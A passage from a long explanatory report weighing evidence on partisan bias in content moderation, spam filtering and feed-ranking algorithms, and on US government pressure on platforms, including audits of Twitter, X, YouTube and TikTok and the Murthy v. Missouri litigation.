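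The panels of ordinary people in the *Nature* study provide a check on expert bias. According to *Reason*, the politically balanced panel gave relatively high marks to conservative outlets such as the *New York Post* and the *Daily Mail*, as well as to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. It gave the lowest marks to sites such as Before It's News and Real News Right Now. The gap between the two sides persists even when only Republicans rate the sites, so bias among left-leaning experts is unlikely to explain it.

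Still, the panels rated whole sites, and people may distrust a site just because they have never heard of it. Site ratings also don't measure the reliability of single stories. The Hunter Biden laptop article that Twitter blocked came from the *New York Post*, one of the outlets the panel trusted.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, avoided both problems by studying individual posts and relying on X's users to judge them. In X's Community Notes system, users propose notes on posts they consider misleading, and X publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. The researchers examined 218,382 English-language notes proposed between January 2023 and June 2024, after Elon Musk had bought the platform. They inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts the poster followed, and used a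 language model for unclear cases.

About 60% of the proposed notes were on posts by Republicans. Anyone can propose a note out of dislike, so this figure is weak evidence about the posts' accuracy. For example, users proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, and raters approved only 13. But Republican posts received 70% of the 19,569 notes that raters approved, 2.3 times as many as Democratic posts. The ratio fell to 1.7 or 2.1 when the researchers used only one of their two methods for inferring party from the accounts a person followed.

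Republicans do not seem to receive more notes because they post more. In a random sample of 474,394 English-language tweets, Renault and colleagues found that Democrats still posted more than Republicans, although the gap had narrowed considerably since Musk's takeover. Partisan Democrats writing unfair notes probably don't explain the result either. If they did, raters from both sides should have rejected a larger share of the notes on Republicans, but they approved 10.4% of those notes, against 6.8% of the notes on Democrats.

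This is strong evidence that left-leaning fact-checkers did not create the whole difference, but weaker evidence of how large the difference is. Raters can approve a note only if somebody wrote one, so the data leave out misleading posts that nobody challenged. Widely seen posts probably attract more notes, and the 2.3 figure is a raw count that is not adjusted for audience size. The researchers adjusted for follower numbers and topic when they compared how often proposed notes succeeded, and the odds were still about 63% higher for notes on Republican posts.

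Professional fact-checkers have to choose their targets too. Sander van der Linden, a Cambridge psychologist, told Jackson that research generally finds that fact-checkers check members of Congress from both parties at equal rates, and that prominence predicts which politicians get checked. That is reassuring about Congress, but it doesn't settle how anyone selects claims from the far larger number that ordinary users post.

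### Which falsehoods get a rule

A platform that applies every rule evenly can still affect one side more through its choice of which falsehoods to prohibit. Reason magazine points out that Trump supporters were more likely to claim the 2020 election was stolen, and argues that Democrats must have shared more of the dubious excuses for Hillary Clinton's defeat in 2016. The magazine gives no figures for 2016, but its argument is sound, because a rule against false claims of election fraud will mostly catch supporters of whoever has just lost.

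In the Community Notes data, the gap between the parties varies by topic. Republicans wrote 82% of the health posts that received an approved note, but 64% of those about the economy. A platform that acted only on health claims would penalise about 4.5 Republican posts for every Democratic one, while a platform that acted only on economic claims would penalise about 1.8. Republicans were in the majority on every topic studied, so in this period the choice of topic could change the size of the gap but not which party was penalised more.

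In December 2020 Facebook announced that it would remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, and in February 2021 it extended this policy to vaccines in general. *The efficacy of Facebook’s vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues, 2023) tracked 316 public pages and groups about vaccines from just before the first announcement until February 2022. Facebook was 2.13 times as likely to remove anti-vaccine pages and groups as pro-vaccine ones (95% confidence interval 1.70 to 2.66).

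Facebook removed 37 of 114 anti-vaccine pages and 12 of 102 pro-vaccine ones. Anti-vaccine pages presumably contained most of the forbidden claims, so their higher removal rate need not mean discrimination against vaccine sceptics, and it is surprising that the ratio between the two rates was so low. Removing about one in eight pro-vaccine pages suggests that Facebook made many mistakes, and mistakes pull the ratio towards 1, as they did for groups A and B. Among Facebook groups, where people discuss a subject together, it removed 28 of 92 anti-vaccine groups and 3 of 8 pro-vaccine ones, though eight groups are too few to support any conclusion. In Jackson, David Broniatowski interprets the results as flawed enforcement rather than political bias, although his research did not examine whether platforms departed from their published policies.

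The vaccine rules did not affect the parties equally, though they named neither. In the Twitter research, Broniatowski and colleagues mapped who retweeted whom in a collection of more than 400 million tweets. They found that communities of vaccine sceptics were closely connected to accounts on the American political right, and communities promoting vaccines to accounts on the left. In the years before the pandemic, vaccine sceptics had increasingly described refusal as a civil right, which brought them closer to conservatives. The health rules therefore also affected political speech.

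A company can defend a rule with lopsided effects by showing that it prevents harm. Facebook would struggle to show that here. Broniatowski and colleagues found that the number of anti-vaccine posts fell, but engagement with them (likes, comments and shares) did not fall significantly on pages, and in groups it was about a third above the earlier trend. People who wanted this material seem to have moved to the pages and groups that remained. These findings call into question whether the rule was worth having, even if Facebook's moderators made no mistakes in applying it.

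### Campaign email and spam filters

Email is easier to study than social media because a researcher can subscribe to both parties' messages and then look in the spam folder. Iqbal, Khan and colleagues did this during the 2020 election for their paper *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (2022). They opened 102 accounts on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, signed up to the mailing lists of the two presidential candidates and more than 200 candidates for Congress, and collected 318,108 emails in five months.

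In accounts that the researchers left untouched, Gmail sent 67.6% of emails from Republican candidates to spam, but only 8.2% of emails from Democrats. Outlook filtered out most emails from both parties, but more from Democrats (95.8%) than from Republicans (75.4%). Yahoo's spam rate was also higher for Democrats, by about 14 percentage points. Company politics could explain all three results only if Google favoured Democrats while Microsoft and Yahoo favoured Republicans.

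These unequal outcomes might have arisen because the campaigns sent different kinds of email, so the researchers paired Republican emails with similar Democratic ones. Some pairs were alike in features such as length, readability, capital letters and number of links, and others used similar words about the same topics. The gaps changed fairly little. Gmail's gap narrowed by 16 or 17 points in two of the comparisons but stayed above 40 points in both.

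That looks like unequal treatment, and the researchers concluded that a sender's political affiliation appeared to play some role. But the paired emails matched only in content. A spam filter may also consider how often earlier recipients complained about a sender, and nobody outside the companies had those records. Iqbal and colleagues suggested that the filters might have learned from voters who marked campaign emails as spam, and said they had no reason to believe the companies had created the biases deliberately.

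Gmail's response to its users fits this explanation. When the researchers repeatedly moved all the campaign emails in their spam folders to the inbox, Gmail's spam rate fell from 67.6% to about 5% for Republican emails, and to zero for Democratic emails. Outlook and Yahoo hardly reacted. Reading the emails made little difference on any of the three services. However, a filter that learns from complaints can also reflect its users' politics. If enough people report a party's emails because they dislike the party, the filter may send those emails to spam even for subscribers who asked for them.

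The Republican National Committee (RNC) and the party's two congressional campaign committees based a complaint to the Federal Election Commission on the Gmail study, but the commission rejected it. In October 2022 the RNC sued Google, which denied the accusation, as Colvin and Liedtke (2022) reported in *Is Google sending Republican fundraising emails to your spam folder?* According to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive RNC Suit Against Google Over Spam Filters*, the lawsuit cited the study's Gmail figures but made a more specific allegation, that Google had diverted RNC emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September 2022.

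A federal judge dismissed the case, and the appeals court upheld the dismissal in January 2026. It held that Google is not a "common carrier" under California law, a category that covers businesses such as airlines and taxi services, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Win in RNC’s Spam Email Case Upheld by 9th Cir* (2026). That holding concerns Google's legal duties, not whether the filter was fair. In *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC’s Lawsuit Over Gmail’s Spam Filter* (2026), on his blog, the law professor Eric Goldman called the evidence of partisan bias in Gmail's filter "never credible" and suggested that Republican emails had probably resembled spam more. But the gap remained when matched emails had similar visible content, which counts against a simple version of that suggestion.

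While the appeal was pending, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission took up the complaint. In the letter *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail*, Ferguson (2025) told Google's parent company, Alphabet, that Gmail reportedly blocked Republican messages while letting similar Democratic ones through, and that this could be an unfair or deceptive practice. He relied on a *New York Post* article about Gmail marking links to WinRed, a Republican fundraising platform, as suspicious. He also cited public comments, the RNC's lawsuit and the political preferences Alphabet's employees had expressed. Ferguson did not systematically compare the two parties' emails or mention Outlook or Yahoo. He threatened a possible investigation but did not announce one, and Google again denied political bias, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025).

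Later reporting suggests that email filtering did go wrong that summer, though not only at Google. *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026) describes research by two economists who found that first-time donations through WinRed ran 75% below normal from 30 June to 15 September 2025 among users of Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo alike. The period ended when Google stopped using a popular spam blacklist that had been wrongly flagging emails. If that account is right, a faulty list caused much of the harm, much as a copied list led Instagram to block the name of a mosque. The drop in donations measures the harm to Republicans, but showing unequal treatment would require equivalent figures for Democratic senders.

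In August 2026 Google announced a Verified Sender Program for political committees of any party, which began on 8 September. Committees can avoid Gmail's usual spam filtering if they verify their identity, meet security requirements and keep their spam rate below 0.3% (Horne, 2026, *Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore political fundraising emails*). The threshold is the same for every party, but if recipients report one party's emails as spam more often, that party's committees will lose the exemption more often too.

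## Whether ranking algorithms favour one side

Accusations of bias are harder to check for social media ranking than for spam filtering. Gmail sorts each campaign email into one of two folders, so a suspicious subscriber can count the ones in the spam folder. A social media feed orders a huge number of posts, and users rarely scroll far enough to see which ones were ranked last. Several research teams have still found ways to check these accusations.

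### How a feed turns engagement into a ranking

Most large platforms rank posts by predicted engagement. When someone opens the app, the software collects candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from strangers. From past behaviour it estimates how likely this person is to like each post, reply to it, share it or follow its author. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, adds the results together and puts the highest scores at the top. With only two kinds of engagement, the sum is:

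score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply)

Suppose a ranking algorithm gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A Green politician's post has a 5% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25. A Blue politician's post has a 10% chance of a like but only a 0.5% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. The Green post ranks higher, although users are twice as likely to like the Blue one. If the company cuts the weight of a reply to 1, the scores become 0.07 and 0.105, and the Blue post ranks higher.

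Nothing in this code refers to a party, but if Green politicians tend to write posts that people argue with, a heavy weight on replies will help the Greens overall. The advantage can grow, because a post near the top collects more replies and its author gains more followers, and the software uses both in its next predictions.

Twitter's engagement ranking favoured a combative style. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared the tweets that the ranking algorithm selected with those in a chronological feed. The algorithm's tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Among political tweets, those the algorithm selected expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations.

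A ranking algorithm that favours angry posts helps one party only if that party's supporters use anger more often or more effectively. Some people inside the industry think the right does. Macpherson quotes a Facebook executive as saying that "right-wing populism is always more engaging". The word "always" makes this a strong claim that needs testing on different platforms and in different years.

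### Three ways to audit a feed

The best way to measure how ranking changes visibility is to keep a random group of users on a chronological feed and compare what they see with what everyone else sees. Because the group is random, a large difference almost certainly comes from the ranking. However, only the company can run this experiment, and the results do not show why the algorithm preferred some posts.

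Researchers outside the platforms can open automated test accounts, often called sock puppets, have them follow or watch chosen material, and record what the platform shows them. Because the researchers control each account's entire history, they know that differences between what left-wing and right-wing accounts are shown don't come from the owners' other interests. But a program that watches hundreds of political videos in a row doesn't behave like most people. The researchers must also decide what a balanced feed would contain, which is often the point in dispute.

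A third option is to pay real users to take part and randomly choose which of them switch feeds. This can show whether a feed changes people's opinions as well as what they see. It works only if the platform offers a choice of feeds and participants stay on the one they are assigned. None of these designs can establish intent, since a company that deliberately favoured one side could produce the same measurements as one that only promoted posts that drew replies.

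### Twitter's own experiment

When Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users worldwide on a chronological one. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compared this group with a sample of 4% of the other users. The two groups had about 11.6 million and 46.5 million people, according to The Conversation. Five of the six researchers had worked for Twitter and the sixth was a paid consultant, which gave them access to the company's records of who saw what.

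They studied tweets from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries, between April and August 2020. A party's reach was the number of users who saw at least one of its tweets, and its amplification was the gain in reach due to ranking:

amplification = (share of the ranked group reached ÷ share of the chronological group reached) − 1

A score of 0% means that ranking made no difference to a party's reach, and 100% means that ranking doubled it. Suppose a country has 10,000 users in the chronological group and 40,000 in the ranked group. If a party's tweets reach 1,000 users in the chronological group (10%) and 10,680 in the ranked group (26.7%), its amplification is 26.7 ÷ 10 − 1 = 1.67, or 167%.

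The user numbers in that example are invented, but 167% is the study's figure for Canada's Conservatives. The Liberals, who were in government, scored 43%. In the United Kingdom, the Conservatives scored 176% and Labour 112%. The largest mainstream party of the right had a statistically significant advantage over its rival on the left in six of the seven countries studied: Canada, the United Kingdom, the United States, France, Spain and Japan. In Germany the difference was not significant. Every major party gained reach compared with a chronological feed, but the left gained less.

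Huszár and colleagues found that the right's advantage in amplification applied to parties as a whole. When they looked at politicians individually, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Both results can hold because a party's reach counts each user once. If two politicians each double their audience, their party gains more when their new readers are different people. An individual conservative therefore could not assume that the algorithm was helping her.

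Twitter's ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate parties in the same country. Whether a party was in government made no consistent difference to its amplification.

For American news, the researchers sorted about 100 million tweets by the political rating of the outlet they linked to. Under ratings from AllSides, ranking amplified strongly right-leaning outlets slightly more than strongly left-leaning ones. Under ratings from Ad Fontes Media, strongly left-leaning outlets stood out with a low score of 10.5%, and the other groups differed little. The two organisations disagreed mostly about which outlets belonged on the left, so part of the measured slant depends on who does the rating.

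The chronological group was still partly exposed to the algorithm, because its members saw tweets that users with ranked timelines had found and shared. The researchers expected this to shrink the differences between the groups, so the true effects of ranking were probably larger than reported.

The researchers could not say why the right did better. Twitter said it had identified "what is happening" but that explaining it was much harder, because the pattern came from interactions between people and the platform. The company argued that amplification is a problem if it results from how the algorithm is built rather than how people use it. These causes can be hard to separate. In the Green and Blue example, users wrote the replies, but the company decided that a reply was worth ten likes.

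Andrew Guess, a political scientist at Princeton, suggested to Jackson that conservative movements may simply have been better at using Twitter's features. Parties can differ in how much they invest in social media and how enthusiastic their followers are. If that is the explanation, Twitter produced an unequal outcome without treating similar cases differently.

### What test accounts found

*Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* (Chen, Pacheco and colleagues, 2021) seemed to contradict the findings Twitter published a month later. The researchers ran 15 automated accounts on Twitter for five months in 2019. Each account began by following one news source, ranging from *The Nation* on the left to *Breitbart* on the right, and then liked, shared and followed at random, with no ability to tell left from right. To detect bias in the feed, the researchers compared the politics of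 the tweets in each account's timeline with the politics of those posted by the accounts it followed. They found no strong or consistent difference.

The two studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues collected timelines through Twitter's interface for outside software, which did not supply the personalised ranking, and they acknowledged that they could not evaluate it. Their more useful finding is that accounts that started with left-leaning sources drifted towards the centre, while those that started with *Breitbart* stayed on the right. The *Breitbart* accounts also ended up in tightly connected groups, where almost 15% of the links they saw came from low-credibility sites. Users' choices about whom to follow and what to share can tilt a feed before any ranking is applied.

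YouTube's algorithm, by contrast, appeared to favour the left. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2023) used 360 test accounts in December 2022 and January 2023. Only 3% of the videos recommended to new accounts were about news and politics, but of these, 42% were from the left and 6% from the right, with most of the rest in the centre. The researchers then had each account watch 30 videos of one political type, followed by 30 of another. On average, an account with a far-right history had to watch only two far-left videos before far-left material dominated its recommendations, while the reverse shift took 29 videos.

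The researchers checked whether YouTube was steering people away from false news, but very few videos of any political type matched headlines that fact-checkers had rated false. Some of the gap may exist simply because the dataset classed late-night talk shows as left-wing, which would make an algorithm that promotes popular comedy look left-leaning.

Other studies of YouTube have produced differing results. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* found that the algorithm mostly recommended videos that matched a user's politics, and did so more the longer very right-wing accounts kept watching. Macpherson cites a 2022 Brookings Institution study in which YouTube moved users of every ideology in a moderately conservative direction. YouTube may have changed between studies, the researchers defined left and right differently,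 and nobody has reconciled the results.

Much of the same team later examined TikTok, where the algorithm chooses almost everything a user sees. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 runs with test accounts set to appear in New York, Texas and Georgia. Partisan accounts first watched up to 400 videos favouring one party, then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. Republican-trained accounts received about 11.5% more material that agreed with them than Democratic-trained accounts did, while Democratic-trained accounts received about 7.5% more material from the opposing side.

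Most of that opposing material attacked Democrats. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of what the Democratic accounts saw, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of what the Republican accounts saw. The researchers built 48 models of what TikTok would have recommended if it had followed likes, comments, shares and follower counts, and none produced a gap as large as the real one.

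TikTok could still have been responding to something the researchers couldn't see, such as how long people watched. An earlier version of the paper, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), estimated that to explain the skew, Republican and Democratic videos would have to differ on any such hidden measure 98 times as much as they differed in likes. This makes engagement alone a less plausible explanation, but doesn't rule it out.

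The training videos were not perfectly matched either, since the Republican ones came more often from independent creators and the Democratic ones from officeholders. TikTok may treat videos from these two groups differently whatever their politics. The team does not claim to know whether TikTok designed the skew. A new account's first week is also weak evidence of what someone who has used the app for years would see.

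The most lopsided figures come from X (formerly Twitter) just before Germany's election in February 2025. In *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election*, Prama, Bagchi and colleagues (2025) had two test accounts follow seven to nine politicians from each of eight parties and saved the top of their feeds every half hour for four weeks. They compared each party's share of the politicians' posts in X's default For You feed with its share of all tweets by German politicians.

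| Party | Share of politicians' tweets | Share of their appearances in the feed |
|---|---|---|
| AfD (far right) | 15.2% | 37.9% |
| BSW (left-wing populist) | 1.4% | 10.6% |
| CDU (centre right) | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Greens | 23.3% | 5.2% |
| SPD (centre left) | 12.5% | 1% |

The AfD's 38% figure is based on how often posts appeared in two nearly identical test feeds, though people sometimes describe it as 38% of all views. The BSW gained even more relative to its output and the centre-right CDU lost, so the feeds did not simply favour the right. Part of the BSW's gain probably comes from the study's design, because the test accounts followed about half of the BSW-aligned accounts in the study and only about one in eight of those aligned with the AfD or the SPD. That difference doesn't explain why the AfD did so much better than the SPD.

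AfD politicians' posts appeared more often partly because they attracted more likes and shares, especially after Elon Musk, X's owner, began publicly supporting the party in December 2024. When Prama and colleagues adjusted for engagement and for whether the test accounts followed the author, AfD and BSW posts still appeared more often than expected. But their statistical model explained only 7% of the variation in how often posts appeared, and 6% without party as a factor. The other 93% came from factors outside the model, such as trending topics and the posts' text and images, so the result is weak evidence that X's code favoured particular parties.

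More recent work on the 2024 American election also found a tilt to the right on X. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an audit by Ye, Luceri and Ferrara that used 120 test accounts. It found that right-leaning accounts gained most from being recommended to people who did not follow them. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports on 1,120 accounts. Political posts made up about 43% of the For You feed, compared with 38% of X's feed of followed accounts, a relative increase of 14.2%. The For You feed significantly amplified right-leaning content but not left-leaning content, although the effects differed sharply between left-wing and right-wing users.

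A ranking algorithm that favours the right on average may still give a left-wing user a feed that looks left-wing. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* used data from volunteers and found that the algorithm amplified far-left friends by 21.8% for far-left participants.

### Whether a feed changes opinions

A political tilt in a feed matters more if it changes what people believe. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The change substantially altered the political content people saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation, according to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026).

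Meta had also introduced emergency measures around that election to limit misinformation. Critics argued that the experiment had therefore compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the ranked one. If they are right, the finding may not apply to Facebook's ordinary algorithm. Jackson mentions a wider complaint from researchers Sandra González-Bailón and David Lazer that platforms, especially Meta, face too little accountability for what they do at critical moments.

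Gauthier and colleagues raised a different problem with the Meta experiment, which tested the effect of turning an algorithm off for people it may have been influencing for years. To learn the algorithm's initial effect, researchers also need to turn it on for people who have not been using it.

They could do this on X without the company's help, because X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023 they recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had used the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 the ranked one. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between people who had to switch feeds and people who kept their old one.

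| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |

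Every effect of switching the algorithm on was statistically significant, and no effect of switching it off was. More participants switched it off than on, so a small sample does not explain the lack of effect in that group. Across all the questions about policies and current events combined, switching the algorithm on produced a small shift of 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It did not change which party people identified with or how warmly they felt towards each side. The shift seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

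Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see in X's chronological and ranked feeds. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one, while liberal posts made up 32.0% and 33.0%. The algorithm boosted conservative posts more, but these users' ranked feeds still contained almost twice as many liberal posts. Liberals and conservatives could each cite part of this result as proof of bias. Ranking also cut the share of posts from news organisations from 26.7% to 11.3% and raised the share from political activists from 21.5% to 27.3%.

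The most likely reason that switching the algorithm off had no effect is that people kept following the accounts they had found while it was on. Participants who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists. Even in their chronological feeds, posts by conservative accounts were then 9 percentage points more common than in the feeds of people who had never switched. These lasting changes in whom people follow could also help explain the result at Meta.

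The asymmetry may instead reflect differences between the people who had chosen each feed. Only about a quarter of the participants had originally chosen the chronological feed, and they were older, better educated and more interested in hard news than the others. The asymmetry persisted when the researchers adjusted for such characteristics, but people who deliberately avoid an algorithm may also react to it differently in ways that a survey does not measure.

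The experiment took place after Musk bought the platform and about a year before he endorsed Trump. His ownership may not explain the tilt, since Twitter's own data showed its ranking favouring the mainstream right in 2020, under different owners. The 2023 results describe only what the algorithm did that summer, and X may have changed it since.

### What outsiders can still measure

Several of these studies would be harder to repeat today. In 2023 Twitter ended free access to its application programming interface (API), which lets outside software read posts in bulk. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking engagement with public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Macpherson reports that researchers find Meta's replacement less informative, and argues that such restrictions help conspiracy theories about moderation spread.

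Missing data limits this research. Prama and colleagues could not collect all the posts they needed for 23 of their 505 accounts. When they wrote, X had last published its ranking code in 2023, without the data that the code works on. Auditors can make only limited use of the weights in a ranking formula if they cannot see the predictions those weights multiply.

Even extensive access to public posts is not enough to show whether an algorithm favours one side, because likes and shares depend on both a post's appeal and how many people the algorithm showed it to. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* acknowledges that the two cannot be separated without view counts. Lists of the most popular Facebook pages, which both sides have used as evidence, have the same weakness.

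Outsiders can still run test accounts, as long as the platform doesn't catch them. TikTok stepped up its detection of automated accounts after 11 November 2024, which ended the audit there before the researchers could study the period after the election. Researchers can also use test accounts to check official data. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) used one account on TikTok and one on Instagram to collect more than 4,000 posts and compare what users see with what the platforms' research interfaces return.

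Researchers can also ask real users to share their feeds through a browser extension, and pay them to change any settings the platform offers. X could end such experiments by removing its chronological feed. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a legal route to platform data, though in early 2025 Prama and colleagues were unsure whether companies would fully comply.

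Outside researchers have no substitute for a random group of users whom the company has kept off the algorithm from the start, and a record of what everyone saw. Guess told Jackson that only regular, transparently designed audits of the major platforms and much better data sharing could show with any certainty whether Twitter's result still holds.

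## How governments pressed platforms, and what changed

Governments can demand data that outside researchers can only request from a platform, and they can threaten a company with lawsuits, investigations or new laws if it doesn't change what it carries. Politicians from both major American parties have made such threats. Democrats have mostly wanted platforms to remove more posts and Republicans fewer, although the second Trump administration has also demanded removals.

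### Hearings and subpoenas

Congress can't tell a platform how to moderate without passing a law, but its committees can make executives testify and hand over documents. In October 2020, two weeks after Twitter blocked links to the Hunter Biden laptop story, Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee questioned the heads of Twitter, Facebook and Google and threatened to weaken Section 230. That law protects platforms from most lawsuits over what users post and what the platforms take down. In March 2021 the same three executives appeared before a Democratic-controlled House committee, where Democrats complained mostly that the companies removed too little and also threatened Section 230. Neither hearing led to the law's repeal.

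Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, issued his first subpoenas to tech companies in February 2023, according to PPC Land's *Google reverses censorship policies after congressional probe* (2025). He wanted to show that the Biden administration had made companies suppress lawful speech. That July his committee scheduled a vote on holding Mark Zuckerberg in contempt of Congress, then shelved it after Meta handed over more documents.

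In September 2025 Google wrote to the committee that the Biden administration had pressed it to remove YouTube videos that broke none of its rules. It also promised to reinstate people it had banned for political speech. But several YouTube executives had testified that the administration did not press them to remove such videos, according to Android Authority's *YouTube execs flat-out deny claims Biden admin pushed for censorship* (2025). The committee's senior Democrat, Jamie Raskin, demanded an explanation. Google was also seeking government business at the time, according to Washington Examiner's *Google extends olive branch to conservatives as it seeks federal contracts* (2025). Executives answering questions about their own work are usually better witnesses than a company writing to a chairman whose party runs the government. The letter is therefore fairly weak evidence of what the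 administration did in 2021, though it is better evidence of what Google wanted when it wrote the letter.

### Private requests over COVID-19 posts

Officials can also informally press a company to change what it carries or says, without a binding order, a practice usually called jawboning. The best-documented American example concerns COVID-19 vaccines, because a lawsuit made officials' messages to platforms public. Much of the record appears in the Supreme Court's decision in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024).

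From early 2021, White House officials questioned Facebook, and less often Twitter and YouTube, in detail about their rules, pushed them to suppress certain content and sometimes recommended policy changes. One official, annoyed that Facebook had left a post up, wrote, "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection". Another wrote that the White House was considering its options. In public, White House spokespeople raised the possibility of changing antitrust law and Section 230.

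Other agencies applied less pressure. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) flagged examples of misinformation, and platforms often asked it to check claims for them. The FBI warned companies about false voting information and foreign influence campaigns. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) forwarded other people's reports of election falsehoods, typically with a statement that it would not reward or punish a company for its decision. Some of these contacts about elections took place before the 2020 vote, when Trump was president.

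In a letter to Jordan, Zuckerberg wrote that senior officials had "repeatedly pressured" Meta's staff for months to censor some COVID-19 content, including humour and satire, and that he regretted not objecting more openly (Meta, 2024). He also wrote that the decisions were Meta's own, including changes to enforcement that it made in the wake of the pressure. He described pressure that probably influenced Meta, but not an order that Meta felt unable to refuse. Tom Emmer, a Republican leader in the House, made a stronger claim than the letter supports when he said it left no doubt that the administration had intentionally attacked free speech, according to The Hill's *House Republicans take victory lap over Mark Zuckerberg letter*.

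### Where persuasion becomes coercion

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restrains the government, not private companies, so whether a request was lawful depends on what officials did. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), officials may forcefully criticise speech and urge a company to drop it, but they may not act in a way that, in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of adverse government action in order to punish or suppress that speech.

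Maria Vullo, the defendant, regulated insurance in New York. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's of London that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated infractions if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this would be coercion, and that an offer to overlook violations can coerce as effectively as a threat to prosecute them. They ruled at an early stage of the case, when a court assumes the allegations are true, so they did not decide whether Vullo had made the offer.

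To decide whether an official coerced a company, lower courts usually consider four things: the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The justices called these helpful guideposts, and no single one decides a case. An official with little direct power can still coerce, and a polite letter can be a threat if its sender is about to decide whether to prosecute.

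Four weeks later the Court decided a case against the Biden administration without applying this test. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users had sued dozens of officials and agencies. The justices ruled six to three that none of the plaintiffs had standing, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. Because the plaintiffs wanted an injunction against future pressure, not compensation, they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict at least one of them because of an official's actions.

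The evidence did not tie the platforms' moderation decisions closely enough to government pressure. Facebook had widened its COVID-19 rules in early February 2021, before White House officials began contacting it. Companies sometimes told officials that a flagged post broke no rule. Jill Hines, a healthcare activist, had the strongest case, but Facebook had started restricting her posts before almost all of its contacts with the White House and the CDC. Those contacts had also largely subsided by the time she sued.

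The majority also found that the trial judge had misread evidence. He had cited a "streamlined process for censorship requests" at Twitter, but the exchange behind that phrase had nothing to do with COVID-19 and began when a White House official asked Twitter to remove an account impersonating Biden's granddaughter.

Justice Samuel Alito dissented. According to the summary National Review published, he argued that Hines did not need to prove that officials were the only cause of her treatment, only that Facebook would predictably respond to their pressure by changing its policies in a way that affected her. He warned that a coercive campaign might now get past the courts if officials ran it with enough sophistication.

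The majority's approach in *Murthy* does make it easier to challenge a demand to delete one person's posts than months of pressure to tighten a rule, although the rule affects far more people. But when a company was already moving in the direction officials wanted, a court that skipped the question of cause would blame the government for decisions it may not have changed. The majority did not decide whether officials coerced the platforms, so neither side can cite the case as a ruling on whether the Biden White House broke the law.

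### How the case ended

The lawsuit continued after Trump returned to office, but the government no longer wanted to defend it. In March 2026 the Justice Department settled through a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce. DiResta (2026) explains in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish* that the decree binds only the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA, covers only five platforms, and protects only the plaintiffs' posts. The agencies may not threaten the platforms with punishment to get those posts suppressed, but they may still tell a platform that something is false or harmful.

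The decree does not bind the White House, whose messages were the most aggressive in the record, and it does not admit that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. Missouri's attorney general nonetheless said the decree acknowledged censorship by the Biden administration, including of the Hunter Biden laptop report, which came out before Biden took office. Louisiana's attorney general presented the decree alongside the dissenters' view that officials had run a "far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign".

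DiResta argues that the defendant had adopted the plaintiffs' account of events. She has a stake in the dispute, because she helped lead research at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which critics accused of taking part in the alleged censorship. But the decree's terms support her argument. We can usually infer something from a settlement about how each side rated its chances, but we can infer very little from this one because both sides wanted the same result.

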